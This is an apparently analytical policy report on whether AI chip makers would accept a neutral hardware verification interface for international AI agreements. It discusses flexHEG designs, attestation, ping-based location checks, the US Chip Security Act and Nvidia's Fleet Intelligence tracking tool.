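# Commercial Incentives of AI Chip Makers to Accept or Resist a Neutral Verification Interface

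## What a neutral verification interface would ask of a chip maker

A neutral verification interface is a common, published way for outside equipment or inspectors to read evidence from AI chips of any make, one that no single maker or state controls. It is still only a proposal. Researchers who study how governments might agree on limits to advanced AI have worked out parts of the engineering, but the companies that design the chips would have to build the interface into their products, open their products to it, or at least not interfere with it. Whether they have commercial reasons to do so depends first on what they would have to give up.

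AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors specialised in the arithmetic of AI models. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers use by the thousand in data centres. Nvidia designed most of the accelerators in use in 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured them. AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei have competing designs. Here, a chip maker is any company that designs AI chips and sells or deploys them, whether or not it owns a factory.

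### Why rival states would want a single interface

Governments are unlikely to hold back their own AI industries on a rival's word, because a state that keeps to a limit while its rival breaks it ends up weaker. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) therefore treats verification as a likely condition of any agreement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) doubts that the major powers could find a third party they would all trust to look inside data centres and report only on compliance, and proposes using hardware instead. Human inspectors remain the more common suggestion. Of the eight proposed agreements that *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares, seven include on-site inspectors, and four include verification mechanisms on the chip and beside it.

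Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. If Nvidia and Huawei each supplied the tool that reported on their own chips, each country's inspectors would have to rely on code from a company under the other country's law. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives several reasons why neither side should accept this. Makers design commercial security features against weaker attackers than a hostile state, and they do less security testing so they can release new chips sooner. Each side may also fear deliberate flaws, since observers have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG.

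Differences between the chips are also a problem, even when makers act in good faith. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes two attempts to move AI workloads from Nvidia's software to Huawei's Ascend chips, and calls the job "far from a recompile". Many of the failures came from the accelerator, its compiler and its library of operations rather than the particular models. Inspectors' measuring software would presumably run into the same differences on each chip unless the makers agreed on what to expose and in what form.

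If states cannot agree on one trusted device, Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each build a security processor. All data would pass through both processors, and the machine would lock if their outputs differed. The blocs would not need a shared supplier, but they would still have to agree on a standard because both processors would have to follow the same specification.

### What the interface would carry

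An inspector needs to establish which chip they are communicating with, what code controls it, and what work it has done.

A chip proves its identity with a secret cryptographic key in its hardware. In a process called remote attestation, the chip uses the key to sign a statement about itself and the software it runs, and the inspector checks the signature against a list of public keys. This process depends on the root of trust, the small piece of hardware and code that all the device's other security checks rely on. The maker typically supplies the list of valid keys. For an agreement between states, Petrie and Aarne propose that each party monitoring production publish its own list, so that anyone could compare them. An attested identity could also support a check on the chip's approximate location.

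Firmware is the low-level code that runs a device's components, and makers usually keep it closed. On chips with secure boot, the hardware accepts only firmware that carries the maker's signature, and rollback protection stops an operator from going back to an older, weaker version. A signed record of the version in use is fairly easy to supply, but finding out what that version does is harder because someone outside the company has to read code that the company treats as a trade secret.

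Workload measurements depend most on the internals of each chip. Petrie and Aarne list five sources for these measurements, which the table shows with some of their weaknesses. Two of the weaknesses, for counters and power, come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 hardware governance mechanisms.

| Source | What it could reveal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the chip | The model's state during training, including snapshots for audit | An attacker might fake readings that travel through several components |
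| Instructions sent to the chip | The kind of computation under way | Useful only if inspectors trust the chip to execute what it receives |
| Network traffic | How many chips combine their work | Misses data that never reaches the tapped link |
| Performance counters | Totals of operations, memory accesses and link use | Designers meant them for debugging, and firmware can reach them |
| Power use | The type of workload, as a cross-check on other sources | Cannot by itself separate AI training from other heavy computing |

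Petrie, Aarne and colleagues combine such measurements in a design they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A small open-source chip, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre, observes the data and instructions that pass between them, and signs certificates about them. A secure enclosure around both chips either preserves visible traces of tampering or responds to it, for example by erasing the keys or permanently disabling the AI chip.

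In Petrie and Aarne's method for counting training operations, for example, each guarantee processor keeps a log of the operations its own chip has performed. When the chip sends data to another chip, it sends the log too, and the receiving processor adds any new sources to its own log and keeps the highest figure for each source. Recording each source separately prevents double counting. With a single running total, if chip A performed 2,000 operations and sent the result to chip B, which performed 1,000 more and sent it back, A would add B's reported 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000 instead of the true 3,000. A log of a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes.

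Data leaving the cluster would carry a signed certificate with the log inside. If a developer began a model on Nvidia's chips and finished it on Huawei's, the count would be right only if both makers' hardware produced and accepted certificates in the same format.

The interface defined above only reads evidence. FlexHEG hardware could also enforce rules, for instance by blocking a chip that lacks a current licence, and its designers want the rules to be updatable if *k* of *n* authorised parties sign the change. A chip maker would have good reason to ask whether an interface it accepted for reading evidence might later be used to block its chips.

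### Four routes, and what each needs from the maker

Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to add these functions to an accelerator: hardware built into the chip or its circuit board, hardware retrofitted afterwards, new firmware, and new software. They compare the four mainly by security and speed, but the options also differ a great deal in how much the maker must hand over.

**Built-in hardware.** The guarantee processor could be a security block on the AI chip's own piece of silicon, or die. Petrie and Aarne expect this option to give the best security and access to data, because signals that stay within the chip are much harder for attackers to alter. The silicon itself need not be expensive. Ansari cites one design with 10,000 security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, which together make up less than 0.5% of the chip's 80 billion transistors.

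The maker would give up privacy and control. Its engineers would have to connect the verification block to internal data paths, and auditors from rival states would need the block's design files. The maker could keep the rest of the chip secret if the checks were confined to this dedicated, open-source block. Outsiders could design the block in 10 to 40 person-years, by Petrie and Aarne's estimate, and could start from open projects such as Caliptra. But only a chip maker could build it into a chip, and nobody could add it to chips already sold.

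**Retrofitted hardware.** A separate verification module, attached to a chip or server after manufacture, requires less from the chip maker. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for it is the network card (network interface controller), which links a server's accelerators to the wider data-centre network. Operators can already replace this card with another company's, as Amazon does in its Nvidia racks. A replacement card could observe and encrypt the traffic passing through it, and might also read the accelerator's memory directly.

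On Nvidia's H100 chip, the path to the wider network carries 128 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, Nvidia's own link between chips, and about 3 terabytes per second between processor and memory. A card on the network path therefore has much less data to handle, but it also captures correspondingly less of the chip's work. To capture more, it would have to read the chip's memory, and for that the outside party would need documentation and perhaps a change from Nvidia. Nvidia supports such reading by other companies' devices, but its confidential computing mode, which protects data during processing, blocked it when Petrie and Aarne wrote.

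The interface would also need the data-centre operator's cooperation. Large cloud companies have their own network cards and protocols, which would be costly to replace. Sealing the hardware against tampering would make it harder for technicians to repair accelerators when they break. Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model, on 16,000 H100s, had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware issues.

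**Firmware.** Existing chips contain small processors that could do some of the checking. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly have between 10 and 40, and one group of these has full access to the chip's memory controllers. New firmware could therefore run low-level checks on chips already in data centres, but secure boot lets only the maker authorise it. The maker could keep its signing key and sign code that others had written and reviewed. It would have to explain its closed system well enough for them to write that code. Under an agreement between states, it might also have to accept that updates take effect only with other parties' signatures.

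An outside party can do almost nothing on the main chip without the chip maker's cooperation. Other companies make some of the surrounding components, and one of them could cooperate if the chip maker refused. Even if the chip maker cooperated, auditors would still have difficulty confirming that firmware on a proprietary chip behaves as described.

Verification software can run on the ordinary processors that manage the accelerators, inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the hardware can attest to. In 2025, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing records of AI training that work this way. Third parties can write all of the software, but they need the chip maker to provide working attestation, including hardware keys, valid certificates and documentation. Petrie and Aarne consider this approach the fastest to deploy, but probably too weak against a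 state with unrestricted physical access to the machines. The software can also show only what ran while it was monitoring, and a developer can run something else without it.

Some checks do not rely on the chip itself. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that records a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The inspector later picks hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data for analysis in a secure facility. If a fraction *p* of records is false, *k* random challenges catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so 3,200 challenges would have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting of 0.1% of records. Optical splitters let each side watch the other's equipment, and the design does not require a processor that both sides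 trust. However, inspectors must physically monitor the whole site, and the taps impede the export of results from a secret computation but do not stop the computation itself. Another external check uses power measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests declared workloads against the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200, using sensors from another company, Amodo Design.

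Verification could therefore go ahead without a chip maker's cooperation, but inspectors would rely more on shallower evidence and on more intrusive control of buildings, which the maker's customers might like even less than the interface.

### Delay and cost

Changes to the chip itself take longest. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that it would take 1 to 4 years to get them into all leading designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to fall out of use at the frontier of AI development, a range based on an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI of how fast new Nvidia chips were displacing old ones in early 2025. Together, the two stages would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when makers begin serious work. If makers began in December 2026, the transition would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034, or later if the growth in computing power slowed. Ansari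 cites a similar estimate from earlier work of 18 months to 4 years for development, then another 4 years for wide deployment. Retrofits or firmware might take 2 to 4 years, if integration proved straightforward.

Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that buyers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% where regulation requires it, and 20% with high-level political backing. The actual increase might be higher or lower than buyers would accept.

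One rack of Nvidia's current Vera Rubin system shows the scale of the costs. Nvidia lists 72 GPUs, 36 general-purpose processors and its own network cards in each rack. The prices here are analysts' estimates, not Nvidia's list price. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* gives Morgan Stanley's estimate of about $7.8 million for large cloud companies. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million*, gives BofA's lower estimate for the Vera Rubin rack, and Zafar, in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, gives a higher one. Petrie and Aarne's percentages refer to cost in general, so applying them to a single rack is only an illustration.

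| Estimated price of one rack | 1–2% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.0 million (BofA) | $60,000–120,000 | $300,000 | $1.2 million |
| $7.8 million (Morgan Stanley) | $78,000–156,000 | $390,000 | $1.56 million |
| $9.1 million (Bernstein) | $91,000–182,000 | $455,000 | $1.82 million |

At the middle price, the 5% allowance comes to about $5,400 per GPU, or $390,000 a rack. In Aarne and Petrie's example, duplicate security parts from two rival blocs might raise the overhead to 10%, or $780,000 a rack. These are large sums, but Morgan Stanley puts the previous generation of rack at only about $4 million, and cloud companies are paying the much higher price of the new one. The increase buys them a faster machine, which verification hardware would not. Still, the price of the parts seems unlikely to be a chip maker's main objection.

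### Five commercial motives

The stronger objections, and the possible attractions, fall under five headings. *Lock-in* is the cost to a customer of switching suppliers, and the pricing power this gives the current supplier. The trouble engineers had moving work to Huawei's chips is an example of this cost. A verification interface could weaken lock-in in small ways, by requiring makers to document internals and by making rival chips equally acceptable to inspectors, but it would not make Nvidia's software run on Huawei's Ascend chips.

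*Liability* is a maker's legal and financial exposure for what its products do or where they end up. A maker may prefer not to see misuse, because it could then come under pressure to stop it. But a maker already under suspicion may welcome independent records showing that it took care.

Opening firmware would take engineers' time, could expose trade secrets to competitors and flaws to attackers, and would end the chip maker's sole authority over updates. These drawbacks matter most for the firmware route and for any built-in design whose checks depend on closed code.

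Export controls, which ban or require licenses for sales of certain goods to certain countries or buyers, currently close some markets to American AI chips. Baker and colleagues argue that if governments could verify how buyers use exported chips, they could replace some country-wide bans with narrower rules, and chip companies could earn more. This potential gain in *market access*, or permission to sell, is the clearest commercial argument for accepting an interface. The argument assumes that the exporting country's government would relax its rules and that the importing country's government would admit chips with inspection hardware inside.

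The last motive is the advantage of a proprietary on-die block. A maker that builds its own security block for verification decides what the block measures and can sell the result as a feature. Aarne and Petrie note that makers often tie such functions closely to their other proprietary systems, so governments cannot easily require competitors to copy the security functions alone. This resembles customer lock-in, except that the regulator is locked in. A maker in this position might support verification and still oppose a neutral interface.

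### Evidence by analogy

Direct evidence of how chip makers weigh these motives is missing. Koopmanschap and Barten review only technical feasibility, leaving out legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions. A limited news search in December 2026, centred on Nvidia, found no public comment by a chip maker on a neutral interface. The closest statement came from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said at a Senate hearing on export controls on 3 December that the US government sets policy and Nvidia's responsibility is to comply, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to "comply fully" with U.S. policy* (2026). That suggests Nvidia would obey a US mandate, though it might still lobby against one beforehand. A promise to follow US policy would also do little to reassure a Chinese inspector.

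The case therefore has to rest on analogy with what companies did when they came under pressure from governments, large customers or treaties to open, monitor or standardise other products, from telephone switches to server security chips. Each of these episodes illustrates one or two of the five motives. A chip maker facing a neutral interface would have all five at once, and no precedent settles which would prevail.

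## Nvidia's opposition to the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, is the closest precedent for a neutral verification interface. It would require checks on the location of advanced AI chips after they leave the United States, to catch diversion, the movement of legally sold chips to buyers or countries that are not allowed to have them. The bill is much narrower than a neutral interface because it covers only the location of exported chips, and any findings would go to one government. Even so, the chip industry strongly resisted it.

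### What the bill would require

In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, said he wanted regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for stopping chips from starting up without a proper licence. The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, includes tracking but not the startup restriction.

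The draft offers several ways to check a chip's location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Someone can inspect the facility, a company can attest to the location, or the chip can answer a location signal. Attestation here means a company's assurance, not a cryptographic statement signed by a chip. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes wording that accepts certifications from "a U.S.-headquartered entity, or its subsidiaries" that keep secure control of the chips. Data centres without an outside network connection could use this option or on-site audits. So a chip maker might be able to comply without changing its chips, depending on what regulators choose.

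The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its definition of a chip security mechanism, which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. The Commerce Department would choose which of these to require and would have to impose the requirement within one year of the bill becoming law, compared with six months in Foster's plan of May 2025. The techniques would have to be "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", which could give a smuggler time to move the evidence. That is a fair reading, although Commerce could presumably still visit unannounced.

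The bill also bars Commerce from interpreting it to require the installation of anything that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. The text gives two examples, a kill switch, which disables a chip remotely, and geofencing, which ties a chip's operation to a permitted area. The wording quoted by the Action Fund stops Commerce from using this law to demand a kill switch. A maker could still build one, and Congress could require one in a later law, so the exclusion is weaker than the prohibition the Action Fund describes.

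### Its place in the defence bill

In July 2026, US lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence law that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

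*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 4 December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three in the 2027 defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. The Chip Security Act was not yet law, and the leaders had not yet released the text of the package, so the Act's final wording may differ from the committee's.

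A year earlier, lawmakers had kept the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips, out of the previous defence bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) credited Nvidia's lobbying. In 2026, lawmakers and advocates told Reuters, for *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026), that Congress was more likely to act after news that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. That news was unrelated to engineering, so the Chip Security Act's progress is weak evidence that Congress had examined Nvidia's technical objections and rejected them.

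### How a ping locates a chip

Ping-based location verification works because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with the secret key in its hardware and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time. The chip can be no farther away than half that time multiplied by the speed of the signal.

Suppose a server in Singapore receives the signed answer after 6 milliseconds. The signal had at most 3 milliseconds for each direction, and light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond:

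200 km/ms × (6 ms ÷ 2) = 600 km

Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the limit would be 900 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip might be in Malaysia or Indonesia but not in Hainan or mainland China.

An operator can delay an answer but not speed it up, so a distant chip cannot pass for a near one. A decoy computer in Singapore would not help a smuggler, because it would have to forward the random number to the real chip and wait for the signature. But the check fails if someone extracts the chip's key and gives it to the decoy. The check's reliability therefore depends on the chip's root of trust, which the maker designs.

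Unintentional delays cause the opposite error. Indirect cable routes and routers lengthen the round trip, and each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible radius. The Action Fund puts the accuracy of such checks at about 50 miles (80 kilometres). A single server could set a limit that tight only if the reply arrived within 0.8 milliseconds, including any processing time that the server cannot safely subtract. The server would have to be close to the data centre, though several servers can also narrow the area by comparing their limits.

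Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters in 2025 that he expected location checks to identify only the country a chip was in. He still thought this would be a large improvement for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, because it could separate chips that had very likely not been smuggled from those that needed investigation. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google already tracks the location of AI chips in its own data centres.

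### Nvidia's case against built-in controls

Nvidia published its argument in August 2025, in a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post opposes any "kill switch" or other built-in control that could disable GPUs remotely without the user's knowledge and consent, but it never mentions the Chip Security Act. China's internet regulator had announced days earlier that it was investigating whether Nvidia's H20 chips contained tracking or shutdown functions, so Nvidia was presumably writing for Chinese customers as well as for Congress.

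Nvidia's engineering argument is that GPUs run in hospital CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, and a control that can override all of them is useful to an attacker for the same reason that it is useful to a government. Good security uses several layers so that no single flaw brings down a system. A kill switch is a single point of failure by design, and if it is wired into the silicon, the maker cannot remove it with an update. Nvidia points to Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in general-purpose processors that governments and industry hurried to eliminate together. A mandate for built-in controls would reverse this policy by making chip makers create weaknesses that they would otherwise have to fix.

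Nvidia cites the Clipper chip as a historical example. The US National Security Agency introduced the chip in 1993 to encrypt communications while still letting the government read them through key escrow, in which someone holds a copy of the decryption key for the authorities. Security researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, and the government's access undermined users' confidence in it. The government abandoned the programme in the face of fierce opposition.

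Nvidia's last argument is commercial. It says built-in controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". This could happen even if nobody ever misused the controls, because a hospital or cloud company abroad cannot know how a future US government might behave and has to plan for the chance that someone in Washington could switch off its equipment. A rival supplier that can credibly promise to have no such control then has an advantage, even if its chips are slower. This is a serious concern for a company that sells worldwide, and it would apply to honest customers as much as to smugglers.

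Nvidia supports open software for diagnostics and performance monitoring if it runs with the user's knowledge and consent. When people compared a GPU kill switch to the feature that finds a lost phone, Nvidia replied, "Optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors."

### The supporters' reply

The Action Fund argues that Nvidia is objecting to a backdoor, which the bill does not require. A backdoor is hidden, whereas the location software would be open to examination and controlled by the chip's owner. The software would use the authenticated channels that Nvidia already provides for remote attestation. It could not slow or disable a chip, even one moved to another country, or access data or models. Companies would hold the location records and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

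The group also uses the argument about foreign buyers in favor of the checks. It says that the US government will block sales to whole regions with a smuggling risk if it cannot tell where chips go, and that buyers there will then look for Chinese alternatives. This is the market-access motive again, but the wording the group quotes does not oblige Commerce to relax any restriction in return for the checks.

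The reply works well for location checks. It transfers less well to a neutral verification interface, which would collect more.

| | Clipper chip | Ping-based location check | Neutral verification interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the design public? | No, the algorithms were secret | Yes, as supporters describe it | Yes, by definition |
| What does it reveal? | The content of communications | Approximate location | Identity, firmware version and evidence of the chip's work |
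| Can it disable the chip? | That was not its purpose | No | No, if it only reads |
| Does it need new hardware? | Yes | No, a software update could be enough | Yes, in the more secure designs |
| Can the owner refuse? | Buyers could avoid the product | The law could make it a condition of export | A treaty would make it compulsory |

### Which objections would still apply

Nvidia's complaint about secrecy does not apply to an interface that anyone can study. The post calls for "independent validation and full compliance with global cybersecurity standards", and a published interface would make both easier. The complaint about remote shutdown does not apply either, provided the interface really is read-only.

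That condition is harder to meet in firmware than in a separate module. Engineers could give a module a connection that can physically carry data in only one direction, and inspectors could examine it. In firmware, the small processor that reads a chip's memory may also be able to change it, and outsiders would have to trust the maker or carry out a difficult code review to rule that out. So Nvidia's objection is weak against a module that only receives data, but considerably stronger against new firmware with deep access to the chip.

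An interface that only reads data from a chip can also do damage. The Action Fund defends the Chip Security Act by saying that it "verifies where chips are, not what they compute", but governments checking a limit on AI training would want to know what the chips compute. An interface that can take snapshots of a model from memory would be valuable to a thief, even with published documentation. Access points built for a lawful purpose attract intruders, as the Salt Typhoon hacking campaign against US telephone companies showed.

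Nvidia's position also depends on consent. The company has said it accepts software that is optional and under the user's control, and the Action Fund quotes this remark to show that location software would meet Nvidia's own standard. But a smuggler who owns a chip could switch the software off. The check is useful only if a chip's failure to report counts as a reason to investigate, which makes the software effectively compulsory. A treaty interface would also be compulsory. The chip's owner would know about it, which removes the worst feature of a backdoor, but it would still fail Nvidia's stated standard.

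A neutral interface might be better than the bill for foreign buyers' trust in Nvidia. These buyers have reason to worry about a check that reports to the US government, but they might accept one that their own governments helped design and that works identically on American and Chinese chips. The interface could also help Nvidia prove that its products contain no hidden controls, though only for the parts of the chip that the interface can inspect.

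Nvidia's remaining fear, that a check will grow into a control, is well founded. In 2025, some policy experts warned that location tracking could lead to more intrusive mechanisms on the chip, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*. Foster wanted a licence lock from the start. In November 2026 he announced that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. Advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, and someone would have to verify it before a chip could connect. The exclusion in the Chip Security Act cannot bind a later Congress. A treaty could protect a maker more firmly, because one legislature could not rewrite the terms alone, but only if the parties agreed from the outset that the interface would never carry commands.

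### Whether makers could comply

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in a November interview with MIT Technology Review, summarised by Newsroom America, Foster said that when Nvidia's representatives discussed the technical questions with him in private, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

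Both statements could be true, because engineers may be confident that they can build a feature that nobody has tried on millions of chips in dozens of countries. Trade associations have argued that the technology must be validated at global scale before any mandate, and the Action Fund answers that nobody can validate it at that scale without deploying it. The group adds that working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100.

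Foster's recollection of a private conversation would be weak evidence alone, since he is a sponsor of the bill, but it fits what Nvidia has said and done elsewhere. The Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". In May 2025, according to Reuters, Nvidia was publicly claiming that it could not track its products after sale. By 30 November 2026, it was requiring neoclouds outside the United States (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their GPUs were (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Three days later, Huang told senators that Nvidia had deployed this software to help detect and prevent smuggling (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Foster's account of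 whether Nvidia can build a location check therefore looks more credible than the association's.

The committee's wording also gives the industry a reason to express doubts about feasibility. If Commerce may require only techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law, each doubt the industry raises could reduce what makers have to do. The association may have been sincere, but negotiators who wanted a neutral interface would do better to question each maker's engineers on the record than to rely on a trade group's assessment.

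Much less is known about Nvidia's American competitors. A news search in December 2026 found no public statement by AMD or Intel on the Chip Security Act. The nearest evidence on AMD is an article in a minor outlet, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Mills reported that the two companies were lobbying the Trump administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill, including the AI OVERWATCH Act. A company can oppose a ban on sales without objecting to location checks, so AMD's view of verification remains unclear, and Intel's is even less clear.

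### What the checks would cost, and who would run them

The most careful independent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It compares methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It favors a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up leads, over alternatives such as inventory software, video inspections and having owners mail chips in. It describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". Pings cost less than inspections in the long run because a server can ping many more chips with little extra work, while inspectors have to visit each site.

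CSET expects the system to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but it also finds significant shortcomings that it thinks the debate has neglected, some of them inherent in the method. A disconnected chip cannot respond, and a missing response may mean that the chip is in China, in storage or broken. Location also does not show who is using a chip. Chinese companies can rent computing time on advanced chips in other countries, and those chips would pass every location check. The negotiators addressed that problem in the AI OVERWATCH Act instead.

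CSET recommends that regulators let companies try different methods first and decide on a mandate after a test period. It also wants a single body to keep track of where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. But CSET prefers that an outside operator certified by BIS run the servers that send the pings and record the answers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip maker that ran them would be reporting on its own customers, and it would already have been paid for any smuggled chip it found. An independent operator would remove that conflict within the United States, but the system would still not be neutral between states, because the operator would need US government approval.

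## Nvidia's own tracking tool and liability for smuggled chips

Nvidia already had its own monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, when CSET recommended an independent operator in September 2026. The service began in 2025 as optional software that helped data-centre operators keep their GPUs healthy. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made it compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States and gave smuggling as the reason. So a chip maker under enough pressure will impose checks on its customers, at least when it owns the tool.

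### What Fleet Intelligence measures

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each GPU server. The agent reads power use, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth, errors and the condition of the links between chips, and sends the readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The customer sees the results on a dashboard. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning it cannot change how the server is set up.

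Most of this is for ordinary maintenance. An idle GPU wastes money, and a rise in memory errors may mean a part is failing. An inspector checking a limit on AI training would also want the power and utilisation figures, but could not rely on them because the agent runs on a machine the operator controls, and a dishonest operator could presumably feed it false readings.

The evidence of a chip's identity is much stronger, because the chip signs it. The agent requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration. The GPU signs them with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia's root of trust, and the agent forwards them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia generated when it built the firmware, then returns a pass or fail. The check runs daily or on demand. A pass means that the chip is genuine and nobody has altered its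 firmware.

Attestation works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence also monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but cannot use attestation to confirm a Hopper chip's identity.

Nvidia has published much less about how the tool establishes location. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, a newly enrolled machine appears as "Unassigned" until the customer puts it in a "compute zone", such as a data centre, a state or a country, so the zone is a label rather than a measured location. TechSpot reported that the dashboard shows where GPUs physically are, and two minor outlets partly explain how. Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets* cites Nvidia as saying that the tool uses network data and system configuration, not GPS. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud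 Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds communications latency, the delay that ping-based checks rely on. But a delay locates a chip only if the chip itself signs the reply, so on Hopper a latency check might show only where the answering server is.

### What is open, and who holds the data

Nvidia (2026) publishes the agent's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read, change and reuse it. The agent can also send its readings to the customer's own monitoring systems. Customers can therefore see what data the agent sends out, which addresses much of the worry about spyware. But Nvidia owns the cloud service that receives the data and checks the attestation, as well as the reference values and the firmware they describe.

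Nvidia's cloud keeps the records for 365 days by default, and the customer can change this period. That is reasonable for maintenance, but an operator could shorten the period to hide records from an audit. A reliable export check would need a minimum period that customers can't shorten.

### From an option to a requirement

Nvidia first presented the software as "opt-in" and customer-installed, and said its GPUs contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. This matched its August 2025 position that monitoring should be optional and under the user's control. In May 2026 it made the service generally available for free.

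In the statement of 30 November, Nvidia says that non-US neoclouds must use its previously optional Fleet Intelligence software so that they can verify the identity and location of their products for audits by BIS, the export-control office. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, calls the overhaul a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

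The tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time, which weakens the claim that monitoring chips in the field is untested. The deployment is still small by Nvidia's standards, since the company says it runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own DGX Cloud service. It is also unclear from the count how many of the chips are outside the United States, where the smuggling risk lies.

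Nvidia needed only enough bargaining power to set conditions for its customers, without changing its chips or waiting for a law. Its earlier insistence on users' consent lasted about 15 months.

### The pressure behind the change

The case that did most to bring this about involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. The Justice Department is criminally investigating possible export-control violations involving the company. *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has blacklisted seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, three of which have Megaspeed in their names. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports documents showing $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts, but the figure deserves some caution because Radar Digital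 is a minor outlet.

Megaspeed denies the allegations. A Justice Department official said on 3 December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia or Huang (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The case became a political crisis for Nvidia largely because the suspected Chinese agent Huang had had a relationship with was a former Megaspeed executive.

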